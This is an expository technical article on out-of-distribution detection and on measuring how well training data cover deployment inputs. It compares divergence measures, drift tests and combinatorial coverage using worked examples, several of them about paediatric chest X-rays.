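# Out-of-distribution detection and measures of how well training data cover a model's inputs

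## What it means for training data to cover an input

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from the data a machine-learning model was trained on. A model's answers tend to be more reliable for kinds of input that have many examples in the training data. An input's coverage is the amount of training data of the same kind as the input.

Cardiomegaly is an abnormally large heart, and one sign of it on a chest X-ray is a heart that takes up too much of the width of the chest. Healthy children have larger hearts relative to their chests than adults do. In *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025) used four public collections of X-rays, mostly from adults, to train neural networks to recognise cardiomegaly. They then tested the networks on X-rays of healthy children aged ten or under from a hospital in Vietnam.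 The networks wrongly detected cardiomegaly more often in younger children, whichever collection they were trained on (the correlation between age and the rate of false alarms was −0.93). Matching the contrast of the images did not remove the effect. In a blog post of the same title, Lu, Hua and Erdman, who co-wrote the paper, put the error rate as high as 50% for children under two.

Children are generally scarce in such data. *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (Cincinnati Children's, 2026) reports that in the published version of the study, 6,026 of the 512,608 patients of known age were children (about 1.2%), and there were 128 adult X-rays for each X-ray of a child. However, the experiment does not isolate scarcity as the cause of the trend with age, because the youngest children are both the rarest in the training data and the least like adults in their anatomy.

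### Training and deployment distributions

Let P be the training distribution, from which the training examples come, and Q the deployment distribution, which produces the inputs the model receives in use. Each example consists of an input x and a correct answer y. Let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities of x under P and Q, or its probability densities if x is continuous.

The density ratio q(x)/p(x) is how many times as frequent an input is in deployment as in training. Suppose 0.1% of a model's training X-rays are of infants and 95% are of adults, but at the children's hospital that adopts the model, 20% are of infants and 5% are of adults. The density ratio is 200 for infants and about 0.05 for adults. The rare-to-common shift in infants is dangerous because many of the model's inputs are now of a kind that was scarce in its training data. The common-to-rare shift in adults does little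 harm by itself. Shares must add up to one, so the two shifts always occur together, and a measure that only records how far the shares moved doesn't show which kind of input became more common.

The support of a distribution is, roughly, the region where its inputs can fall. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, use the standard definition, under which a point belongs to the support if every neighbourhood of it has positive probability. For a finite list of categories, the support is the set of categories with probability above zero. A category with p(x) = 0 and q(x) > 0 lies outside the support of P, and its density ratio q(x)/p(x) has no finite value.

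### Types of shift

Researchers classify the differences between P and Q by which part of the relation between inputs and answers changes. The usual reference for this taxonomy is *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012). The fog and news examples below come from *Distribution Shift*, in the documentation for DataEval, a software library for checking datasets, and from *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025).

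| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x) ≠ q(x) | p(y\|x) = q(y\|x) | A vehicle detector trained on clear days runs in fog |
| Label shift | p(y) ≠ q(y) | p(x\|y) = q(x\|y) | A disease spreads, while its signs on an X-ray stay as they were |
| Concept shift | p(y\|x) ≠ q(y\|x) | p(x) = q(x) | A story that is local news for one paper is world news for another |
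| New classes | Some y has p(y) = 0 and q(y) > 0 | The list of answers open to the model | A disease appears that no training label names |

Real shifts are seldom of only one kind. Label shift, for instance, usually also changes the relation between input and answer. A sign on an X-ray might be ten times as common in sick patients as in healthy ones. A patient with the sign then has about a 9% chance of having the disease if 1% of patients are sick, but about a 71% chance if 20% are sick, even though the image is the same.

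Whether a change in the data counts as concept shift or covariate shift can also depend on what the input includes. Doctors accept a higher heart-to-chest ratio as normal in children than in adults. If x is that ratio alone, the move from adults to children is partly a concept shift, because the same ratio calls for different answers in the two groups. If x also includes age, the relation between x and the correct answer can stay fixed while young ages become more common, which is covariate shift.

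Covariate shift assumes that p(y|x) stays the same between training and deployment, but no training data can test this assumption outside the support of the training distribution P. As Chen and Xia show, P does not determine p(y|x) at inputs that have zero probability under it, so the claim that p(y|x) "stays the same" there has no definite content. Their measure of concept shift avoids this problem by comparing answers between pairs of training and deployment inputs, mostly close neighbours, instead of at a single input.

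### Common, rare and absent inputs

Training data may contain many examples of a given kind of input, a few, or none. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate the difference with a traffic-sign recogniser for European roads. Everyday signs are common in its training images. An unusual European sign may appear in only a handful of them, and the recogniser may fail to learn it. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the engineers designed the system for, and the training images probably contain no examples of it.

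Chest X-ray collections also cover patients to different degrees, depending on age. According to *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging*, children account for under 1% of the images in the NIH collection, under 2% in CheXpert and about 3% in PadChest. Erdman and colleagues used all three collections. Most of the children in them are older, so infants are nearly absent.

The remedy depends on whether a kind of input is rare or absent. Developers can give rare examples more weight in training, but this does not help when there are no examples to weight. It is also hard to tell from a sample whether a kind of input is rare or absent from the underlying distribution. A kind of input with a true frequency of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 10,000 independently drawn examples, so an empty category does not prove that p(x) is zero.

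Error tends to grow as examples become fewer, for two reasons. The first is sampling error. An estimate of a 10% disease rate has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points with 10,000 patients and 6 points with 25, and learning what a disease looks like from 25 images is a harder version of the same problem. The second is that training usually minimises the average loss over all the examples. If children make up 1% of them, a change to the model that lowers error on adults by 0.1 points and raises it on children by 9 points still improves the average, because 0.99 × 0.1 is slightly more than 0.01 × 9. A sufficiently flexible model may be able to fit both groups without this trade-off, but it still has few examples of children to learn from.

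Neither reason implies that a model must fail on kinds of input absent from its training data. It may have learned features that carry over. For example, fluid around a lung can look much the same in a 12-year-old and a 40-year-old. In *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial tool on 958 X-rays of children aged 2 to 14. Its makers had trained it on 262,445 adult X-rays. In about 94% of pairs of one abnormal and one normal X-ray, the tool gave the abnormal one the higher score. The figure was 96% for ages 7 to 14 and 91% for ages 2 to 6. The study left out children under two, for whom one would expect the worst results.

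The adult threshold transferred less well than the ranking. Raising it from 15 to 44.5 on the tool's scale of 0 to 100 increased the share of normal X-rays that the tool correctly passed from 82% to 92%, while the share of abnormal ones that it caught fell from 87.5% to 80%. (The researchers chose the new threshold on the same children, which probably flatters it.)

Such success seems uncommon. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies that applied adult-trained tools to children without adapting them, and all but two reported worse performance. The tools found 68–100% of lung nodules in adults but 26–68% in children, and across tasks the deficit was greatest at age two and under. Low coverage is therefore a reason to expect more errors, but it does not prove an error in any given case. High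 coverage does not guarantee a right answer either. Hodge and colleagues point out that poor choices in training can leave a model unable to recognise a sign for which it had adequate data.

### Whole datasets, single inputs and the word "coverage"

Comparing datasets and judging single inputs are separate tasks. Comparing datasets measures how far Q as a whole has moved from P, using tools such as KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the density ratio over deployment inputs, and RMSE, which summarises the differences between category frequencies. To classify a single input as out-of-distribution (OOD) or in-distribution (ID), a detector computes a number called an OOD score and compares it with a threshold.

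A test for drift across a batch can disagree with a test of each input. DataEval notes that a batch may pass a drift test while containing a handful of anomalies, too few to affect the overall result. One infant among a thousand adult patients could be missed this way. The reverse can happen when a hospital moves its model to a clinic for patients over 75. The age distribution changes drastically, but if the training set held thousands of X-rays from people of that age, no single patient is unfamiliar.

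An OOD input is one that comes from a distribution other than P, but a single X-ray doesn't show which distribution produced it. An adult's X-ray from a new hospital may look exactly like the training images. Researchers who test detectors therefore usually label images as ID or OOD by their source, or by whether they belong to one of the training classes. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) describes a newer convention that counts an image as ID if the model classifies it correctly and as OOD otherwise. Under this convention, OOD detection means predicting the model's errors, which is a different goal from finding unfamiliar inputs.

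The word "coverage" has two other meanings in neighbouring fields. In conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible answers instead of one, it means the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer, called interval coverage here. In selective prediction, where a model may decline to answer, it means the share of inputs the model answers, called acceptance rate here. Neither number measures how much training data is similar to a given input. A model trained only on adults has an acceptance rate of 100% even for infants if it never declines. Prediction sets with an interval coverage of 90% overall may reach only 50% for a group that makes up 1% of patients, if interval coverage for everyone else is 90.4%.

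### Dependence on the representation

To count examples "of the same kind", one must first decide what makes two inputs alike. One can compare their raw features (age, blood pressure, the pixels of an image), group them into bins such as age groups, or measure the distance between their embeddings, the vectors a neural network uses to represent them. Every measure of coverage depends on this choice, and the choice can hide a gap in the training data. The following invented example has 10,000 training X-rays and 1,000 from deployment.

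| Age group | Training | Deployment | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 0 (0%) | 100 (10%) | none (division by zero) |
| 2–17 | 2,000 (20%) | 100 (10%) | 0.5 |
| 18 and over | 8,000 (80%) | 800 (80%) | 1 |
| 0–17, merged | 2,000 (20%) | 200 (20%) | 1 |

With three bins, a tenth of the deployment patients belong to a group with no training examples. Merging the two younger bins makes children 20% of both datasets and adults 80%, so any measure that compares these frequencies shows a perfect match. Bins that are too fine cause the opposite problem. If each bin is one exact arrangement of pixels, almost every new image falls into an empty bin, and the measure counts all those images as absent from the training data.

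Embeddings avoid fixed bins but not the underlying problem. DataEval warns that distances between embeddings don't reflect differences that the network represents poorly. If a network trained on adults maps an infant's X-ray close to that of an adult with an enlarged heart, the infant's X-ray will appear well covered even though the model goes wrong on it.

Whether an input belongs to a new class can be similarly ambiguous. Yang and colleagues consider a classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles. A cat belongs to a new class if the classes are "dog" and "vehicle", but if the classifier has in effect learned to separate animals from vehicles, a cat is an unusual member of the animal class.

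### AUROC and FPR@95

Tests of detectors for single inputs often report two numbers. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more unusual than a random ID input, with ties counting as half. A detector that guesses at random scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.0. FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. These errors are called false positives because ID is the positive class here, whereas in the X-ray study a false positive was a healthy child diagnosed with cardiomegaly.

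Suppose a detector gives ten inputs the following scores, where a higher score means more unusual:

- ID inputs: 1, 2, 3, 5, 7
- OOD inputs: 4, 6, 8, 9, 10

Pairing each of the five OOD inputs with each of the five ID inputs gives 25 pairs. The OOD input with score 4 outranks three ID inputs, the one with score 6 outranks four, and the other three outrank all five. That makes 3 + 4 + 15 = 22 correctly ranked pairs, so the AUROC is 22/25 = 0.88. For FPR@95, the threshold must accept at least 95% of the ID inputs, which means all of them when there are only five. The detector therefore accepts every input with a score up to 7, including the OOD inputs with scores 4 and 6, so FPR@95 is 2/5, or 40%.

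A detector can thus rank most pairs correctly and still accept two in five OOD inputs as ID. FPR@95 is also more sensitive than AUROC to a few unusual ID inputs. If the ID input with score 7 and the OOD input with score 6 swapped scores, AUROC would rise only from 0.88 to 0.92, while FPR@95 would fall from 40% to 20%.

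## Comparing category frequencies with RMSE, KL divergence and symmetric divergences

A simple way to compare training data with deployment data is to sort both into the same categories, such as age groups, and compare how often each category occurs. Let k be the number of categories, pᵢ the share of category i in training and qᵢ its share in deployment. Each measure below turns the two lists of shares into one number, which is zero when the lists match. The divergences use natural logarithms, so they are measured in nats.

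| Measure | Formula | Largest possible value | If P and Q swap places |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | √[(1/k) Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)²] | √(2/k) | Stays the same |
| KL(Q‖P) | Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) | Infinite | Changes |
| KL(P‖Q) | Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) | Infinite | Changes |
| Jeffreys divergence | Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) | Infinite | Stays the same |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M is the average of P and Q | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | Stays the same |

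Unlike the other measures, KL divergence can change when the two distributions are swapped. KL(Q‖P) averages the logarithm of the density ratio over deployment inputs, while KL(P‖Q) averages the logarithm of the inverted ratio over training inputs. Jeffreys divergence is the sum of the two. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2025) shows that Jeffreys divergence is identical to the population stability index (PSI), which lenders use to check whether their applicant population has changed since they built a credit model.

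### A shift and its reverse

Suppose every chest X-ray shows either an adult or a child. In case 1, children make up 1% of the training images and 50% of the deployment images. This shift is dangerous because a category that was rare in training becomes common in deployment. In case 2, children make up 50% of the training images and 1% of the deployment images. Adults rise from 50% to 99%, but they were already common in training, so the shift does little harm.

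| Measure | Case 1: children go from 1% to 50% | Case 2: children go from 50% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Jeffreys divergence (PSI) | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| KL(Q‖P) | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| KL(P‖Q) | 0.64 | 1.61 |

In case 1, KL(Q‖P) is 0.5 × ln(0.50/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.50/0.01) = −0.342 + 1.956 = 1.614. In case 2, it is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.50) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.50) = 0.676 − 0.039 = 0.637. Reversing the shift exchanges KL(Q‖P) and KL(P‖Q), so their sum, the Jeffreys divergence, is 2.25 in both cases. The RMSE and the Jensen-Shannon divergence are also the same in both cases, so an analyst who knows only these three measures cannot tell the dangerous shift from the harmless one.

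Another weakness of RMSE is that it depends on differences in percentage points, not on ratios. With two categories, a rise from 0.01% to 1.01% gives an RMSE of 0.01, and so does a rise from 50% to 51%. The first rise makes the category 101 times as frequent as it was in training, and the second makes it 1.02 times as frequent. KL(Q‖P) is about 0.037 for the first rise and 0.0002 for the second.

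The RMSE also depends on how many categories the analyst lists. In case 1, adding 98 categories that occur in neither dataset lowers the RMSE from 0.49 to 0.07 but doesn't change the divergences.

### KL divergence in each direction

KL(Q‖P) is the most useful measure in the table for judging coverage. In *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023) chose it for DetectShift, their method for testing which kind of shift has occurred, because averaging over deployment inputs gives the most weight to the regions where most of those inputs lie. Ba (2026) also uses KL(Q‖P) by default in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*. Ba describes it as sensitive to new kinds of input in deployment, and KL(P‖Q) as sensitive to kinds of training input that disappear.

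However, KL(Q‖P) does not measure how dangerous a shift is. It is 0.64 in the harmless case 2, but only 0.14 if children, a poorly covered group, rise from 1% of the images to 10%. An alarm with a threshold of 0.5 would go off for the harmless shift and not for the dangerous one. This happens because KL(Q‖P) averages the logarithm of the density ratio over the inputs. The logarithm is 2.3 for children in the dangerous shift, but they make up only 10% of the inputs, while in case 2 it is 0.68 for adults, who make up 99%.

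Because KL(Q‖P) is an average, a small group adds little to it even when the training data barely cover that group. Suppose a disease appears in 10 out of a million training images (0.001%) and in 1% of deployment images. The density ratio for those images is 1,000, but KL(Q‖P) is only about 0.059. Two common categories shifting from an even split to 67% and 33% give the same value. On Ba's rough scale, 0.059 is a moderate divergence and anything above 0.20 is large, so the harmless case 2 would count as large. Poor coverage of a small group shows up more clearly in the higher moments of the density ratio and in the coverage profile, a curve of how often the ratio exceeds each level.

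If a category is absent from training, KL(Q‖P) is infinite, whether the category makes up half of deployment inputs or one in a million. An infinite value correctly indicates that the training data lack a category, but not how many inputs belong to it.

KL(P‖Q) has the opposite problem. In the earlier example with three age groups, infants rose from 0% to 10%, older children fell from 20% to 10%, and adults stayed at 80%. KL(P‖Q) is 0.14 there, and all of it comes from the older children. The infants' term, 0 × ln(0/0.1), is zero by convention. More generally, if a new category takes a share s of deployment and all the others shrink in proportion, KL(P‖Q) equals −ln(1 − s), which is only 0.01 when s is 1%. But KL(P‖Q) is infinite when a category disappears from deployment, although this does the model no harm.

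Jeffreys divergence is infinite whenever either KL value is. Jensen-Shannon divergence is always finite, because M has a positive share for every category that occurs in P or Q. In the example with three age groups, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.043.

Because of this stability, Jensen-Shannon divergence barely distinguishes rare categories from absent ones, although the two call for different remedies. A category that makes up 10% of deployment data adds 0.035 to the divergence if it is absent from training data and 0.032 if it makes up 0.1% of that data.

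### Empty categories and the choice of bins

According to Ba, common industry remedies for infinite values are to set the infinite term to zero or to merge bins until none is empty. Both can hide gaps in the training data. Setting the term to zero removes the category that the training data lack, and merging infants with older children made the earlier example look like a perfect match. Ba recommends Jensen-Shannon divergence when some categories are small.

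Another remedy is smoothing, which adds a small amount to each category's frequency. *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* proposes a smoothed version of the PSI that adds 1/N to both frequencies inside the logarithm, where N is the total number of examples in the two datasets.

The example with three age groups had 10,000 training images and 1,000 deployment images, so N is 11,000. The term for infants is then 0.1 × ln[(0.1 + 1/11,000)/(1/11,000)], or about 0.70. If both datasets were ten times as large, with the same frequencies, it would be 0.93. The result is finite, but its size depends partly on the amount the analyst adds. Listing the empty categories alongside the smoothed value is safer than relying on that value alone.

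The same paper simulated the problem with continuous data, comparing 1,000 values from a normal distribution with 50, 100 or 1,000 values from a normal distribution shifted by up to 2.5 standard deviations. When standard software chose the bins, the ordinary PSI was finite in only 4 of 1,800 simulations, because in all the others at least one bin was empty in one of the samples. With four wide bins it was mostly finite, but small samples with large shifts still often left a bin empty. The smoothed index was close to the exact divergence for large samples and tended to exceed it for small ones.

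Fine bins also inflate the result through random noise, as Sudjianto and Burakov warn. If training and deployment samples of 1,000 examples each come from the same distribution, Ba's approximation gives an average PSI of about 0.018 with 10 bins and 0.20 with 100 bins. Merging categories into coarser bins can lower a KL, Jeffreys or Jensen-Shannon divergence but never raise it.

The choice of bins can make the PSI asymmetric. Analysts often cut a continuous variable at percentiles of the training data, such as every tenth percentile. Swapping the datasets would then change the bins and usually the PSI. Ba, citing Yurdakul and Naranjo, notes that the PSI is exactly symmetric only when the categories do not depend on either dataset.

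DetectShift avoids bins by training a classifier to tell which dataset an example came from. If the classifier is given equal numbers of training and deployment images in case 1, an image of a child is 50 times as likely to come from deployment as from training. These odds are the density ratio. If the datasets differ in size, the method corrects the odds for the difference. DetectShift then estimates KL(Q‖P) by averaging the logarithm of the estimated ratio over held-out deployment inputs.

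This works for images and text, where a list of categories would lose most of the information. Maia Polo and colleagues also use it to separate covariate shift from changes in the relation between inputs and answers. The KL divergence of inputs and answers together equals the divergence of the inputs plus the average divergence of the answers given the inputs, so subtracting the first term from the total gives the second.

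The method assumes that the support of P contains the support of Q. If some deployment inputs lie outside the training support, the true divergence is infinite, but a classifier trained on finite data will usually still give finite odds, so the estimate may look normal even though the training data have a gap.

### The number of training examples

None of the measures in the table depends on the number of training examples. In case 1, a training set of 1,000 images contains 10 X-rays of children, and a training set of a million contains 10,000. The shares are the same in both sets, so the RMSE and every divergence are the same, even though sampling error is about 30 times as large with 10 X-rays as with 10,000.

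Significance tests account for the number of examples, but they are designed to test whether chance could explain the difference between two samples. If n training examples and m deployment examples come from the same distribution and both samples are large, nm/(n + m) × PSI approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom for k categories, a result that Ba takes from Yurdakul and Naranjo. With two categories, the 5% threshold is 3.84.

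For 1,000 deployment images, case 1 gives a value of about 1,126 if the training set has 1,000 images and about 2,249 if it has a million. The larger training set doubles the evidence of a shift, even though it covers children far better. The test result therefore doesn't show how well the training data cover the deployment images, because more training data make a given shift easier to detect but less dangerous.

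A confidence interval gives some indication of the number of examples. In Ba's formula, the standard error of KL(Q‖P) with m deployment inputs and n training inputs is √(A/m + B/n), where A is the variance of ln(q/p) over deployment inputs and B is the variance of q/p over training inputs. In case 1, A is 5.3 and B is 24.3. With 1,000 deployment images, the 95% interval is 1.61 ± 0.34 for the training set of 1,000 and 1.61 ± 0.14 for the training set of a million.

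The interval is wider for the smaller training set because that set has only ten children, which also makes the normal approximation behind the interval rough. But a small deployment sample also widens the interval, so its width doesn't measure coverage either.

### Cut-offs and tests for drift

Companies that monitor models often compare the PSI with fixed cut-offs. Ba quotes bands of "little change" below 0.10, "moderate change" from 0.10 to 0.25 and "significant change" from 0.25. Sudjianto and Burakov give lower cut-offs, treating a population as stable below 0.02 and a change above 0.10 as significant and a reason to recalibrate the model. A PSI of 0.15 is therefore a moderate change under the bands Ba quotes but a significant one under Sudjianto and Burakov's cut-offs.

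Neither set of cut-offs accounts for sample size. With ten categories and 100 examples in each sample, the 5% threshold for the PSI is 0.338, so a "significant change" of 0.30 could be due to chance. With 1,000 examples in each sample, the threshold is 0.034. *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* advises against any universal cut-off, because a change's importance also depends on which variable changed and how serious the model's errors are.

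In one of Ba's examples, a banking chatbot sorts 5,000 requests a week into five categories. From one week to the next, questions about account balances rise from 25% to 33%, billing falls from 18% to 15%, and two other categories shrink. The PSI is about 0.036, which counts as little change under the usual bands. But the test statistic is about 91, well above the 5% threshold of 9.49, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the change.

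KL(P‖Q) is 0.018, with a 95% interval from 0.011 to 0.025. Ba concludes that the drift is real but small, and not an emergency. (In another example, Ba reports a PSI of 0.061 for a larger drift and argues that the usual bands would miss it. The frequencies in that example actually give 0.20, which falls in the band for moderate change.)

Ba's main test is the G-test, a likelihood-ratio test that compares each sample with the frequencies in the two samples combined. If both samples have n examples, its statistic equals 4n times the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them. That divergence is the same for case 1 and case 2, so the G-test gives identical results for both cases when the samples are equally large.

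Ba locates a drift by dividing the statistic into a contribution from each category, and interprets a positive sign as a rise in that category's share. When the test compares two samples, however, no contribution can be negative, so the sign doesn't show whether a share rose or fell. In the chatbot example, billing contributes a positive 15% of the total even though its share fell. An analyst has to compare the frequencies to find the direction of the change.

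Several further errors can make such tests misleading:

- **Scaling.** Some analysts multiply the PSI by m instead of nm/(n + m), which is correct only if the training frequencies are known exactly. With equal samples and five categories, this raises the rate of false alarms from 5% to about 32%.
- **Small counts.** The chi-squared approximation requires an expected count of at least 5 in each category. The rare categories that matter most for coverage are the likeliest to fall short, and Ba recommends an exact or simulated test for them.
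- **Repetition.** If a team tests once a week at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 93%.

Sudjianto and Burakov propose a different test, which divides the PSI by its standard error and treats the result as normally distributed when nothing has changed. This conflicts with the chi-squared result. The chi-squared test is sounder because the PSI cannot be negative, and the term that would make it approximately normal vanishes when the two distributions are equal. DetectShift tests for a change in the inputs without either approximation. It shuffles the labels that record which dataset each example came from, recalculates the divergence many times, and checks how often a shuffled value is at least as large as the real one.

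### When to use a symmetric measure

A symmetric measure is the right choice when a change in either direction matters. Suppose children's share of a hospital's X-rays suddenly falls from 20% to zero. The model's coverage problem shrinks, but the cause may be a broken data feed. KL(Q‖P) is only 0.22, less than for many harmless shifts, while the Jeffreys divergence is infinite. Sudjianto and Burakov prefer the PSI for monitoring because it is very sensitive and missing a real drift is often worse than a false alarm.

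A symmetric measure also makes sense when neither dataset is the reference, as when comparing several hospitals with one another. The square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence is useful here because it obeys the triangle inequality, which means the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* claims the same property for its smoothed PSI, but the paper's formulas contradict this. For two normal distributions with a standard deviation of one, the Jeffreys divergence is the square of the distance between their means. Moving the mean by one unit twice therefore gives divergences that add up to 2, while moving it by two units at once gives 4.

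*Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of Jensen-Shannon distance at Microsoft to compare users' requests to an AI assistant with the test set, rather than the training data. Privacy rules prohibit the engineers who evaluate the assistant from reading the requests, so software labels each request in 21 respects, such as purpose, formality and language. A language model assigns most of the labels, and the researchers compare the label frequencies.

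They considered several other measures, including Euclidean distance, and chose Jensen-Shannon distance because it rises sharply when a category is common on one side and absent on the other. Dividing the divergence by ln 2 and then taking the square root gives a distance between 0 and 1. It is 0.53 in both case 1 and case 2. A symmetric measure suits a test set because the set can mislead engineers either by leaving out requests that users often make or by including many that users never make.

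To make the distances easier to interpret, Levit and colleagues shuffle the test set's frequencies among the categories 50,000 times and calculate the average distance between the shuffled versions and production traffic. They divide the real distance by this average and subtract the result from 1, setting negative scores to 0. A score of 1 means the distributions are identical, and 0 means the test set is no closer to production than a shuffled one is on average.

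For a task in which the assistant creates spreadsheets, a test set that engineers assembled by hand scored 0.28 overall, while a synthetic set that matched a week of production traffic scored 0.92. The assistant's average accuracy rating was 4.29 out of 5 on the hand-assembled set and 3.71 on the synthetic one, which suggests that the hand-assembled set's mismatch with production traffic had made the assistant look better than it was.

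Shuffling can give odd results when frequencies are nearly equal. If production traffic splits 51% to 49% between two categories and the test set splits evenly, shuffling the test set changes nothing. The score is then 0, although the two distributions are almost the same.

### Relative distributional shift

A measure with a sign might seem to solve the problem of direction. Locey and Stein (2024), in *Measurement and comparison of distributional shift*, propose one called relative distributional shift. It requires the categories to be in a fixed order. Let Fⱼ be the combined share of the first j categories. The distributional shift of a single distribution is

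DS = (Σ Fⱼᶻ − 1)/(k − 1), with z = (k + 1)/k.

DS is 1 if everything is in the first category and 0 if everything is in the last. The relative shift from training to deployment is DS(Q) − DS(P), which is negative if the data moved towards the end of the list and positive if they moved towards the beginning. Locey and Stein apply the relative shift to images and use DS itself to study family incomes, where the order is meaningful because the bins run from low to high.

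With two categories, z is 1.5 and DS is the first category's share raised to that power. If the list in case 1 starts with adults, the relative shift is 0.50^1.5 − 0.99^1.5 = 0.354 − 0.985 = −0.63. If it starts with children, the relative shift is 0.50^1.5 − 0.01^1.5 = 0.354 − 0.001 = +0.35. The sign of the same dangerous shift therefore depends on which category comes first. If age groups are listed from youngest to oldest, the sign shows roughly whether patients became younger or older, but not whether the training data contained enough patients of the ages that became more common.

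One could instead list the categories from most to least common in training, so that a negative sign would suggest a move towards rarer kinds of input. In case 1 this gives the right answer, −0.63. But DS combines all categories into one number, so opposite movements can cancel out. Suppose the training shares are 50%, 45% and 5%, and the deployment shares are 70%, 10% and 20%. The relative shift is +0.02, a slight move towards the common categories, although the rarest category's share has quadrupled.

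## Counting the categories and combinations missing from the training data

A training set can include every value of every feature and still lack some combinations of values. Suppose the training photographs for a classifier of huskies and wolves show wolves only in snow and huskies only in towns. The classifier can get every training example right just by recognising snow, but it will then call a husky in snow a wolf. Comparing the frequencies of one feature at a time would not reveal the missing combinations.

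### Combinatorial coverage

Software testers have a method for finding missing combinations. Many faults appear only when certain settings occur together, and most involve no more than four settings. Testers therefore choose a small number t and check that every combination of t settings occurs in at least one test.

A t-way value combination is a choice of t of a dataset's features and a value for each. If there are k features with v values each, there are C(k, t) × vᵗ possible combinations, where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t features out of k. Combinatorial coverage is the share of these combinations that occur in the dataset.

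Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, give an example with three features and four animals.

| Animal | Hair | Live birth | Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | No | Yes | Ocean |
| Wolf | Yes | Yes | Woods |
| Otter | Yes | Yes | Ocean |
| Owl | No | No | Woods |

Each of the three pairs of features has four combinations of values, which makes 12 two-way combinations. Ten of them occur in the table, so the coverage is 10/12, or 0.83. Coverage is 1 for single values (t = 1) and 4/8, or 0.5, for all three features together (t = 3).

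The two missing pairs are "hair, no live birth" and "no live birth, ocean". Platypuses and echidnas are the only living mammals that fit the first, and most fish fit the second. Combinatorial coverage counts both gaps equally, although the second matters far more for classifying animals.

The main objection to the measure is that most possible combinations never occur naturally. Cody and Freeman (2023) report in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* that critics of its early uses in deep learning raised this objection. The formal definition counts only valid combinations, so an analyst can exclude the impossible ones once someone has identified them.

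### Set-difference combinatorial coverage

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed comparing two datasets with each other instead of with every possible combination. If S is the training data and T the deployment data, their set-difference combinatorial coverage is

SDCCₜ(T \ S) = (number of t-way combinations in T but not in S) / (number of t-way combinations in T).

A value of 0 means the training data contain every combination found in deployment, and 1 means they contain none. Despite the name, a high value indicates poor coverage.

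Suppose a model trained on the four animals above is deployed on an orca, an owl and a salmon. The salmon has no hair, lays eggs and lives in the ocean.

| Pair of features | Combinations in training | Combinations in deployment | Only in deployment | Only in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair and live birth | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Hair and habitat | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Live birth and habitat | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
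| Total | 10 | 7 | 1 | 4 |

One of the seven deployment combinations is absent from training, so SDCC₂(T \ S) is 1/7, or 0.14. In the other direction, four of the ten training combinations are absent from deployment, which gives 0.40. Only the smaller number reflects a risk. The four unused training combinations are harmless, but the model will encounter egg-laying ocean animals in deployment and has no training examples of them.

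Set-difference coverage can therefore change when the two datasets are swapped, unlike RMSE and the symmetric divergences. However, it only records whether a combination is present. The measure is 0 whether children rise from 1% of X-rays to 50% or fall from 50% to 1%, because both datasets contain both age groups. A single X-ray of a child in the training data is enough to produce this result.

Some evidence links missing combinations to errors. Lanus and Freeman describe a model that was trained to recognise aircraft in images of Southern California and did worse on images of Northern California. A model trained on the northern images did no worse on the southern ones. The northern images covered 10% more of the southern images' pairs than vice versa. This fits the theory, but two regions can differ in many other ways.

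*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) reports that models classified modified images of handwritten digits more accurately when the training set contained all of an image's combinations. Lanus and Freeman also report that adding a few target images to the training data raised accuracy more when the images were chosen by set difference than when the same number were chosen at random.

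### Set-difference coverage and classification errors

Cody and Freeman (2023) tested the link with errors more broadly, on six public datasets of 178 to 3,810 examples. They sorted each continuous feature into five bins and trained three classifiers (a decision tree, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier) on 80% of the data. They divided the other 20% into examples each classifier got right and those it got wrong, and calculated set-difference coverage for each part with t = 2, 3 and 4. They took a large difference between the two parts to mean that the measure predicts errors.

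They repeated the calculation after metric learning, which transforms the features so that examples of different classes lie further apart. Six datasets and three values of t gave 18 comparisons, each using the best of three metric-learning methods. The learned features produced a significantly larger difference than the original features in 10 comparisons and did at least as well in 15. The learned features did worse only on the Rice dataset, which contains two varieties of rice, at all three values of t.

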